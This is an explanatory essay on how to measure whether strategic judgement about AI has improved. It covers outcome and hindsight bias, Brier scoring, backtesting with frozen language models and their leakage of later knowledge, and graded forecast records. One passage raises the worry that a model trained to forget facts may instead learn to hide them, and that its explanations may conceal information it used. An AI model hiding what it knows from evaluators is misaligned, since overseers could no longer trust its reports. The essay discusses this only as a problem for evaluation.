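# Measuring whether strategic judgement about AI has improved over time

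## What strategic judgement about AI is, and what it would mean for it to improve

Strategic judgement about artificial intelligence is judgement about what people should do about advanced AI, or about major facts that the answer depends on, such as how soon it will arrive or how dangerous it will be. "Advanced AI" roughly means systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or more. Organised work on these questions began in the early 2000s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, was founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, was founded in 2005. Companies, governments and charitable foundations now pay people to do similar work and act on some of their conclusions. There is no agreed way to measure whether those conclusions have improved over the past two decades.

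Michael Aird, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, places strategy between values, which concern what is worth caring about, and tactics, which concern details. For example, he counts whether attackers in a nuclear war would aim at weapons or cities as a strategic question, but not which cities they would hit. He also wants questions where a different answer would change what somebody does. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Owen Cotton-Barratt says strategy work includes asking which kinds of safety work will be plentiful and which scarce, so that resources can go to the scarce kinds.

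### Five questions

Aird asks how faster AI development affects existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Slowing AI down would give safety research and governments time to catch up. But if only careful developers slow down, careless ones take the lead. And if computing hardware keeps accumulating during the delay, progress may jump afterwards.

One strategic question about AI is whether the leading project should be far ahead of its rivals. A long lead lets it stop and test a worrying system without losing its place. But a long lead also puts a great deal of power in one organisation, and the hope of getting one gives everyone a reason to race.

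Aird splits the question of whether AI progress will be gradual into two, because progress could be gradual up to human-level AI and abrupt after it, or the reverse. People can expect warnings and a chance to correct mistakes if change is gradual, but if it is abrupt, they will have to rely on what they prepared beforehand.

The level of risk from AI depends in large part on how hard it is to make advanced systems safe, and on whether companies and governments would deal with the problem adequately if nobody made a special effort. Aird also asks whether, if AI is very risky, clearer evidence of that will appear, and whether people will then behave better.

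The last question is whether work meant to reduce the risk could increase it. A safety technique may also make a system more useful, and so speed up development of the next system.

The answers lean on each other. Somebody who changes their mind about gradual progress will probably have to think again about slowing down.

### Forecasts, reasoning and advice

Some of these questions are about what will happen, and others are about what to do. A person can get better at answering either kind without getting better at the other, and using a forecast to decide what to do is a separate skill.

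Suppose that in 2015 an adviser expects human-level AI around 2060, so she tells a foundation to spend its money on training young researchers. If AI then advances much faster than she expected, her forecast was poor, but her reasoning may have been good, because training people makes sense with 45 years to spare. Her advice may even turn out well if the researchers finish their training just as employers need them. Another adviser might foresee the pace exactly but have hardly any argument for his conclusion that his country must race, because he never asked how racing would affect the chance of an accident.

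Improvement in strategic judgement about AI can mean more accurate factual forecasts, sounder reasoning from facts to advice, or better advice. Forecasts are the easiest to grade, since many of them can eventually be checked against events. Advice is much harder to grade. Grading a recommendation to pause, for example, would require knowing what would have happened without the pause, or with one if nobody paused, and only one of these outcomes can be observed.

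### Good decisions and good outcomes

Outcomes alone don't show whether someone's strategic judgement was good. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that people who took short timelines to powerful AI seriously are "looking increasingly correct". That may be a fair remark about their forecasts, but it doesn't show whether they had good grounds at the time or whether their recommendations were wise.

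Psychologists call it outcome bias when people rate a decision by its result even though they already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though the descriptions were otherwise identical. Across all seven matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count,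 and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions of a case, so some repeated the rating they remembered giving. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the physician or the patient had decided. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

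Baron and Hershey tried to rule out the possibility that raters might have reasonably taken a patient's death as a sign that the physician had missed something. They used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the outcome gives no evidence about whether the decision was good. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

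Their last experiment went further by including a case in which the worse choice had the better result. They asked 111 students to imagine a partner who draws cards for both of them, with each getting $20 for a red card. The partner draws first from a deck of unknown make-up, and then from an ordinary deck that is half red. A red first card is some reason to think the unknown deck is rich in red cards and to stay with it, while a black one is a reason to switch. The partner switched either way, so the partner who lost had chosen better than the partner who won, but the students tended to favour the winner. When the partner won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the partner decide again, and one became less willing. When the partner lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

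Baron and Hershey still allow two fair uses of outcomes as evidence. First, if a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some sign of a bad decision. Second, people can learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions. The first use applies to AI fairly often, since outsiders seldom know what the head of a laboratory knew when approving a system. The second mostly does not apply to the big strategic choices, which are made only once or a few times, but it does apply to forecasts, which people can make by the hundred.

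### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For yes-or-no questions it is the mean squared difference between the probability given and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

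Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer five questions. Each question is whether the best AI system will pass a certain mark on a certain test by the end of the year. The last column shows the answers from a mechanical rule, which extends a line through past results and gives 80% if the line passes the mark in time and 20% if it does not.

| Question | Passed? | Ana | Ben | Trend rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
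| 1 | Yes | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | Yes | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | No | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.183** | **0.144** | **0.040** |

Ana and Ben lean the same way on every question, and both are wrong about the fifth. Ana does better on the other four, but her confident miss on the fifth gives her a squared error of (0.95 − 0)², or about 0.90, which outweighs her lead on the other four. Ben therefore scores better than Ana overall, but the rule in the last column, which takes no thought, beats them both.

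A simple baseline is a mechanical forecast, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a judge has to beat to be credited with skill. Without one, a low Brier score is hard to interpret, even though lower is better. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so overstating or understating it can't improve the expected score. The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and under 0.05 for an event that is 95% likely. A forecaster's scores can therefore improve a good deal from one year to the next just because the questions got easier.

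Calibration is a narrower idea. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Ana said 95% four times and the event happened three times, which looks like overconfidence. But a well-calibrated forecaster who says 95% each time will still miss at least one of five questions about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence against her. Checking calibration takes many questions. A calibrated forecaster can also be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

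Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to lead. It competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Researchers who study forecasts about AI often compare superforecasters, who have a proven forecasting record but usually no special knowledge of AI, with AI specialists.

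### Two questions, and the growth of the effort

Even if strategic judgement about AI has improved, the effort people put into strategy may not be the cause. Events have also shown everyone a great deal about AI, whether or not they had reasoned well beforehand.

The effort itself has certainly grown, though the figures for strategy alone stop at a forecast for 2017. In February 2017, on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, Seb Farquhar estimated that organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines had spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and FHI, and $6.56 million in 2016. He put strategy spending at $0.80 million in 2014, $0.93 million in 2015 and $1.50 million in 2016, and forecast $2.14 million for 2017. Strategy spending almost doubled between 2014 and 2016, while its share of the total fell by half, from 46% to 23%. (Farquhar's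 text says strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the figures in his table give about 60%.) One reader asked in the comments, "What even is AI strategy research?", a sign of how young the field was.

Recent sums are much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. It is unclear how much of that pays for strategic thinking, although in 2025 the foundation set up a team to work out what to do if AI transforms the world within a few years. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the funding platform Manifund, covers 13 funders. Its estimates as of 1 November add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice where one funder gives through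 another. The 2026 total is nearly three hundred times Farquhar's figure for 2016, but he included company spending on safety and Manifund counts grants and donations, so the comparison is meaningful only to an order of magnitude.

Head-counts are even rougher. About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, about 100 of them on non-technical work such as policy and governance. By 2025 the total was about 1,100, with about 500 in non-technical work. These counts leave out many academics and include people whose work is only loosely related. Later recounts have also tended to raise the early figures, so the true growth was probably less steep.

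Most of the money and many of the people therefore arrived very recently. Any record of judgements going back ten or twenty years mostly covers a few dozen people working on small budgets, and it can hardly reflect the results of the large sums spent in 2025 and 2026 yet.

People have proposed, or could propose, several indicators of whether judgement has improved. Researchers can grade forecasts about AI each year and check detailed scenarios and models of AI progress against events. They can ask experts the same questions at intervals to see whether the average answer has moved and whether opinions have converged. They can also track which theories about advanced AI their supporters abandoned and which recommendations were reversed, and count how often someone finds a crucial consideration, an argument or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort. Raters can grade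 reasoning without waiting for the outcome, and experimenters can give some people more time, training or information than others and compare their judgements.

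## Telling better reasoning apart from more evidence

Someone who judges AI better in 2026 than in 2018 may have learned to reason better, or may just have eight more years of evidence. To tell which, researchers would need to know how well that person would have judged AI in 2018 with the evidence available in 2026, and in 2026 with only the evidence available in 2018.

Suppose a group of strategists answers the same questions about AI in the 2030s, once in 2018 and again in 2026, and somebody eventually grades both sets of answers. The Brier scores below are invented.

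| | Evidence of 2018 | Evidence of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoners of 2018** | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **Reasoners of 2026** | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The group's score improved by 0.12, from 0.30 to 0.18. If the reasoning changes first, the score goes from 0.30 to 0.27, so reasoning accounts for 0.03 of the improvement and evidence for the other 0.09. If the evidence changes first, the score goes from 0.30 to 0.20, so reasoning accounts for only the remaining 0.02. Neither order is more correct. The results differ because, in this example, the new evidence helps the weaker reasoners slightly more, as might happen if the facts had come to take less skill to interpret.

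The disagreement of 0.01 is a minor problem. The bigger one is that researchers almost never observe 0.27 or 0.20, because each group of strategists works with the evidence of its own year. With only the 2018 group's 0.30 and the 2026 group's 0.18 to go on, better reasoning could explain all of the improvement or none of it, and reasoning could even have got worse. For example, if the 2018 group would have scored 0.15 with the evidence of 2026, reasoning declined by 0.03 while the scores improved.

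The distinction between reasoning and evidence is also unclear. Good strategists may see which experiment is worth running. In the table, the result then counts as evidence, even though their reasoning led to it.

There are five partial ways around the missing cells.

### Giving today's reasoners only the old evidence

The bottom-left cell is hard to fill by asking people in 2026 to forecast from a file of 2018 documents, because they know what happened next and people are bad at setting such knowledge aside. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known.

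The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) describes his classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper. He gave students a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four outcomes was, given the passage. Twenty students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average. Another 20 read the same passage with an added sentence reporting a British victory, and gave it 57.2%. Groups told that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in stalemate, gave those outcomes higher probabilities than the students who were told no result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

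The students also judged the evidence differently depending on who they thought had won. One statement in the passage was that the British officers had become cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students rated the relevance of each statement on a seven-point scale. In one group, those who thought the British had won gave this statement 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who did not know the outcome.

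Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high, which was not significantly lower than 10.8. He allows that people can reasonably learn from an outcome, since someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has one more case to go on. But these students were trying to ignore the outcome and mostly couldn't.

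Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment most relevant here, in which people try to ignore the outcome. The bias may well be stronger for AI, because people in 2026 have lived with the outcome for years, while the students had read one sentence about an obscure war.

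Even the file of old documents may be biased. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a web search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Someone who uses a current search engine to collect AI research from 2018 will probably find too much of the work that later proved important.

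Researchers could limit the bias by choosing questions whose outcomes few people remember, such as a minor test result from 2019. That doesn't help with the big strategic questions, because their outcomes are well known.

### Auditing whether an error was avoidable

Auditors could instead check whether a careful person could have avoided each error people made, given what was known at the time. If avoidable errors became rarer, that would suggest better reasoning, regardless of how much new evidence had appeared.

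Suppose two advisers said in 2018 that AI systems probably would not write useful computer programs by 2025. The first had read none of the research, while the second had read all of it and estimated a 15% chance that AI would do so. An auditor should call the first adviser's error avoidable. The second adviser may not have made an error, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven.

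But auditors know the outcome too. In Fischhoff's third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed to the others by an average of 8.7 points. Auditors will therefore tend to think the right answer was obvious at the time, and to mistake bad luck for bad reasoning. In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to this work, Fischhoff gives the example of Pearl Harbor, where people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that had been hard to distinguish from noise before the attack. He took the example from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who concluded that some surprises are unavoidable, so plans have to work without certainty.

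Unfair auditing distorts the trend only if it is worse for some periods than others, and it is probably worse for older judgements. Events have already exposed many of the mistakes of 2018, but not most of the mistakes of 2026. An audit today would therefore find more avoidable errors in the older judgements, which would make it look as if people had improved.

A careful audit would cover judgements that turned out right as well as wrong. The auditors would also write down what evidence was available, and what probability it supported, before they learned the result. They could do this for obscure forecasts, but hardly for whether language models would become important, because they already know that they did.

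### Comparing people at the same moment

People who answer the same question on the same day can all read the same public evidence. If people who have worked on AI strategy for years answer better than newcomers, the difference can't come from evidence that became public between 2018 and 2026.

Better forecasts could still come from private information or selection. Staff at AI companies see systems before the public does. People who stay in a field for ten years may have been better judges from the start, or may have kept their jobs because an early guess came true. An experimenter can remove the selection problem by assigning people to training at random. Researchers have also divided the gaps between forecasters into bias, information and noise.

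If experts were ahead of newcomers by 0.03 in 2018 and are still ahead by 0.03 in 2026, their lead doesn't show that anybody has improved. A growing lead would be better evidence, as long as the newcomers are the same sort of people in both years. But newcomers in 2026 have often read what the experts wrote. If that work is good, newcomers will have learned from it, and the lead may shrink because the work succeeded.

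### Measuring against a simple baseline

A mechanical rule stays the same over time, so any improvement in its scores on the same questions must come from the evidence. Forecasting tournaments often compare people with such rules.

Suppose a rule that extends past trends would have scored 0.28 on the questions in the table using 2018 data, and 0.19 using 2026 data. The strategists' score went from 0.30 to 0.18, so they were 0.02 worse than the rule in 2018 and 0.01 better in 2026. By this estimate, 0.03 of their improvement came from better reasoning and the other 0.09 from more evidence.

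The answer depends heavily on the rule. A "no change" rule might score 0.35 in both years, which would make the whole 0.12 look like better reasoning. Each rule also uses only a small part of the evidence. The trend rule improves with more data points, but it can't use a new paper explaining why the trend is about to stop. A strategist in 2018 could have improved by reading that paper, without reasoning any better, and the comparison would wrongly count the improvement as better reasoning.

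Hindsight can also bias the choice of rule. Researchers in 2026 can easily pick a trend that happened to continue, so they need to fix the rule in advance. Advice, such as whether companies should pause, has no obvious rule to score.

### Testing revisions

Researchers can also look only at how a forecaster's probabilities change, without knowing what evidence she had or even the right answer.

A rational forecaster can't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average. If she says 30% today but expects to say 40% next month, she already has grounds for 40% and should say it now. She may well expect to change her mind, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by how likely they are, must cancel out.

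Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. They define uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero when she is certain. When she moves from p to p′, the difference between the movement and the fall in uncertainty is:

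(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

She knows p before she revises, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. For a rational forecaster, p − p′ is zero on average, so the whole expression is also zero on average. The same is true of the sum over many revisions, so a rational forecaster's total movement equals, on average, the total fall in her uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance that both are heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so her average movement is 0.1875, the same as her starting uncertainty.

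Suppose a forecaster repeatedly estimates the chance that a country will pass a particular AI law this year. Her estimates are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, and finally 0 when the year ends without the law passing.

| Revision | Squared change |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 to 0 | 0.25 |
| **Total movement** | **0.59** |

Her uncertainty fell from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to zero, so her forecast moved almost three times as much as a rational forecaster's would on average. She seems to overreact to news.

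But one path is weak evidence of irrationality, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal only on average, over all the ways the year could have gone. The person watching the coins is perfectly rational, and half the time she moves more than her starting uncertainty. The law's prospects may really have changed that much during the year. Movement is never negative, so if it averages 0.21, it can reach 0.59 or more at most about 36% of the time (0.21/0.59). That is too often to rule out a rational forecaster. To do so at the usual 5% level by this reasoning, a single path starting at 0.3 would need a movement of 4.2. A tighter bound that Augenblick and Rabin derive lowers this to about 2.5.

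The test is much more useful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Individuals also seem to differ consistently in how much excess movement they show. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Researchers could follow AI strategists in the same way and see whether their excess movement shrinks over the years. They wouldn't have to wait for the questions to resolve, because the equality holds over any stretch of time.

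The test misses some important errors, though. A forecaster who starts with the wrong probability but responds sensibly to news will usually pass. Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 paths from a forecaster who started at 60% when 50% was right, and their test detected the error 6% of the time, barely more often than it would flag a forecaster who made no error.

Strategists also often revise dates rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no series of changes in an expected value is too volatile to be rational if the range of possible values is unknown. If somebody's expected date for human-level AI goes from 2060 to 2035, then to 2055 and 2030, that alone doesn't show an error. To detect one, we would need them to state how uncertain they were each time, or to give the probability that human-level AI arrives by some fixed year.

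Stronger evidence could also change the result. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone with this habit will revise their beliefs too much when the news about AI comes in small hints, and too little when it is decisive. If the news became more decisive between 2018 and 2026, their excess movement would fall even if their reasoning stayed the same.

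### How weather services do it

Weather forecasts have improved over the decades because computer models got better and because satellites and other instruments supplied more observations. Meteorologists can separate these causes using reforecasts, in which they run one fixed version of a model on decades of stored observations. For each past date, the model forecasts the following days using only the observations made up to then, and the meteorologists compare the forecast with the actual weather.

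Since the model stays the same, any improvement in its scores between, say, 1995 and 2025 must come from better observations or from weather that was easier to forecast. Meteorologists can then compare the reforecasts with the forecasts that weather services issued at the time to see how much the model contributes. A current model running on observations from 1995 fills the bottom-left cell of the table, and an old model running on current observations would fill the top-right one.

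This works because a weather model contains no record of whether it rained in Paris on a particular day in 1995, even if its builders adjusted it to fit past data. A strategist can't be tested the same way, because nobody can preserve her reasoning as it was in 2018 or remove eight years from her memory in 2026. The closest substitute is a method that somebody wrote down. If she published a formula in 2018 for predicting the date of human-level AI from trends in computing power, anyone can apply it to the data of 2026, but most judgement is never written down as a formula.

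### Language models as frozen reasoners

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its training cut-off, and usually stays fixed after that. It therefore looks like the missing frozen reasoner, whose reasoning stays the same while the evidence changes. In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed training models only on text up to some past date. A model that stopped at 2019 would have no information about the pandemic, so researchers could test how well it forecast the next few months as news came in. Testing a forecaster on past events in this way is called backtesting. Researchers could measure the value of new evidence by giving such a model old documents and then newer ones. They could also use it to test new methods of reasoning on old evidence.

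Evans estimates that a model might need 50 trillion words, and that training a state-of-the-art one might cost more than $200 million. Keeping later knowledge out is also hard. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes a team that trained a model on text up to the end of 1930. A book from 1925 may have a preface from a 1960 edition, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Evans adds that some later knowledge will unavoidably get in, because what people preserve from the past depends on what they later cared about.

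The easier alternative is to tell a current model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of the questions were known before any of the models' cut-offs, and the answers to the other 276 came after all of them. The models did much better on the older questions, as they would if they remembered the answers. Telling the models to use only what was known before 2023 still left 52% of the gap. Fischhoff's students had similar trouble ignoring outcomes they already knew.

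The older questions may have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose cut-off came before that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cut-off came around the end of it, scored 0.136. On questions that were new to both, DeepSeek was slightly worse. Some of DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions may have come from a few more months of ordinary news rather than remembered answers. Either would spoil the experiment in the table, where a reasoner with old evidence should have no later news.

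Models seem particularly bad at ignoring the indirect effects of what they have learned. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), instructions made three models set aside later facts about 82.5% of the time, but only 19.2% of the time for events causally related to what the models had to predict.

Even a little leakage can greatly improve a model's forecasting score. Suppose a model without leakage would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. This example follows a formula from *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which also shows that the usual check for leakage is unreliable. The check compares a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its cut-off, and treats better scores on the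 earlier questions as a sign of memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie applied the same comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cut-off. The check wrongly indicated leakage in four of the five, because the models had more information about the period just after their cut-offs than about later months.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate skill, recent knowledge and memorised answers, however many questions there are. The problem is similar to the one in the two-by-two table, and solving it also requires something beyond the scores. One option is to look for a sudden jump in a model's error at its cut-off, because ordinary knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. Using such methods, they found no significant leakage at the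 tested cut-offs in five models that the usual check would have flagged. Backtests can therefore be usable, although these methods could miss a small leak.

Some researchers hope to solve this problem through training. *TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want, to teach it to rely only on evidence from before a given date. It argues that a model doesn't have to forget later facts as long as it doesn't use them. *The Memorization Problem* (2025) objects to the related idea of training models to forget, because nobody can tell whether a model has forgotten something or has learned to hide it. The same worry applies to *TEMPO*. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a way to check a model's explanation claim by claim for later information, but a model may use such information even when its explanation shows none. Li and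 colleagues found that models trained to reason at length gave explanations with almost no sign of later knowledge, yet had a larger gap than the other models.

The choice of questions can give away answers too. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the question was settled by 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found similar problems in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another.

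A more basic obstacle for the period since 2018 is that current models can be backtested only over the few months since their training cut-offs, according to FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting systems. Backtesting on older events requires older, much weaker models, and those from 2018 were too weak to produce anything useful about AI strategy.

Leakage mostly affects attempts to give a new reasoner old evidence, and it is easier to give an old reasoner new evidence, at least from now on. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and a copy saved in 2026 will be the same in 2034. Researchers in 2034 could give it the latest evidence on questions that are still open, and its training data couldn't contain the answers. They could then compare how much eight years of evidence had improved the model's judgement with how much human strategists' judgement had improved over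 the same years. The model might use the evidence quite differently from a strategist of 2026, though, so the comparison would give only a rough idea of how much the strategists' reasoning had changed.

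## Forecasts on AI graded year after year

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research, business and politics, probably has the longest yearly record of graded forecasts about AI. Each edition ends with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. The report has graded 69 predictions so far. In the table, accuracy counts a partial as half a hit.

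| Edition | Accuracy | Hits | Partials | Misses | Predictions graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2019 | 75% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2020 | 69% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2021 | 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2022 | 61% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2023 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2024 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2025 | 45% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| **All editions** | **57%** | **33** | **13** | **23** | **69** |

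There is no upward trend in the scores. The first four reports scored 58%, and the last four scored 56%. The share of full hits fell from 53% to 44%, but the share of misses also fell, from 37% to 31%, because the later reports have more partials.

### Authors who grade themselves

Each prediction is supposed to name an event, a threshold and a deadline. A prediction is graded "partial" if it was broadly right but failed a condition, for example because the right thing happened on too small a scale. The authors publish a one-line reason for every verdict and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials.

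Some of the hits also look generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists every verdict. One 2021 prediction was that small image-recognition models would match the record holder's accuracy with a tenth of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The authors counted it as a hit because a model scored 89.5%, against the record of 90.9%, with about a fifth of the parameters. In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the American top ten or Spotify's list of the year's top hits, and they counted a hit because an earlier song "already did this" and another had reached number 27 in Germany. They say they never edit a prediction after publishing it, but the 2024 report broadened one about an AI company acquiring a chip company to "acquires or builds", and they counted that as a hit too. Grading all three as misses would lower the score for 2021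 from 50% to 38%, and for 2023 from 60% to 40%.

The 2025 score is even less certain, because half of the predictions were partials. One was that opposition to data centres would sway some American elections in November 2026, and the authors graded it before the elections took place. The score would have been 70% if all five partials had been hits and 20% if all had been misses.

In July 2026 the authors broke down 57 of their predictions by topic. They scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. They conclude that they predict technology and the companies building it better than they predict dealmakers and governments. That may be true, but geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, and the authors scored 67% on the six about policy.

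The authors blame most of their misses on timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The prediction would have been more useful to anyone planning AI strategy in 2018 than most of the hits. The authors still defend the one-year deadline, because a forecast without a deadline can never be wrong about timing. Other misses came from underestimating investors' enthusiasm. For example, they expected investment in humanoid robots to tail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. They also sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company.

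### Too few questions to show a trend

Even if the authors had become much better forecasters, this series would probably not show it. Suppose they have a 57% chance of being right on each of ten questions a year. By the usual 5% standard, two years differ by more than luck would explain only if the gap is larger than:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 10) ≈ 0.43

That is 43 percentage points. After a year at 57%, even ten hits out of ten would barely count as an improvement. (Half credit for partials makes the scores slightly less variable, which lowers the gap to about 39 points.)

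Pooling several years helps, but not nearly enough. Suppose the authors' true hit rate rose from 57% to 67%, which would be a substantial improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, which statisticians call 80% power, researchers would need this many questions in each period:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.10² ≈ 366

At ten questions a year, that would take about 37 years before the improvement and another 37 after it. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Forecasts about AI often succeed or fail together, because a single breakthrough can settle several of them, so the number of questions needed is higher.

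The flat record is therefore weak evidence that nothing improved. The 2-point fall between the first four reports and the last four is compatible with a true rise of nearly 20 points or a slightly larger true fall. The yearly scores also vary no more than chance would produce if the hit rate had stayed at 57% throughout, so the good year in 2019 and the bad one in 2025 need no special explanation.

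### Metaculus's record

Metaculus has more questions, and its users give probabilities. In May 2023 it published a study of its own record on AI. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the community's forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. Both beat the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, which is a very low bar. On 88 questions about quantities or dates, the community's error was 0.096 on a comparable scale, against 0.172 for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

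Luck still matters a lot with 64 questions. When Metaculus simulated scores assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, nearly a quarter came out worse than 0.207. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes another 64-question test, which compared an AI forecaster with prediction markets. The researchers said this was too few questions to tell the two apart.

In an earlier study, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found a Brier score of 0.2027 on 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments. Comparing this with Metaculus's 0.207 doesn't show whether forecasters improved, because the two studies probably share many questions and they scored forecasts differently. Dillon used the forecast a quarter of the way through the time each question was open, while Metaculus averaged over the whole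 period, including the last weeks, when the answer may be nearly obvious. Neither study gives scores by year.

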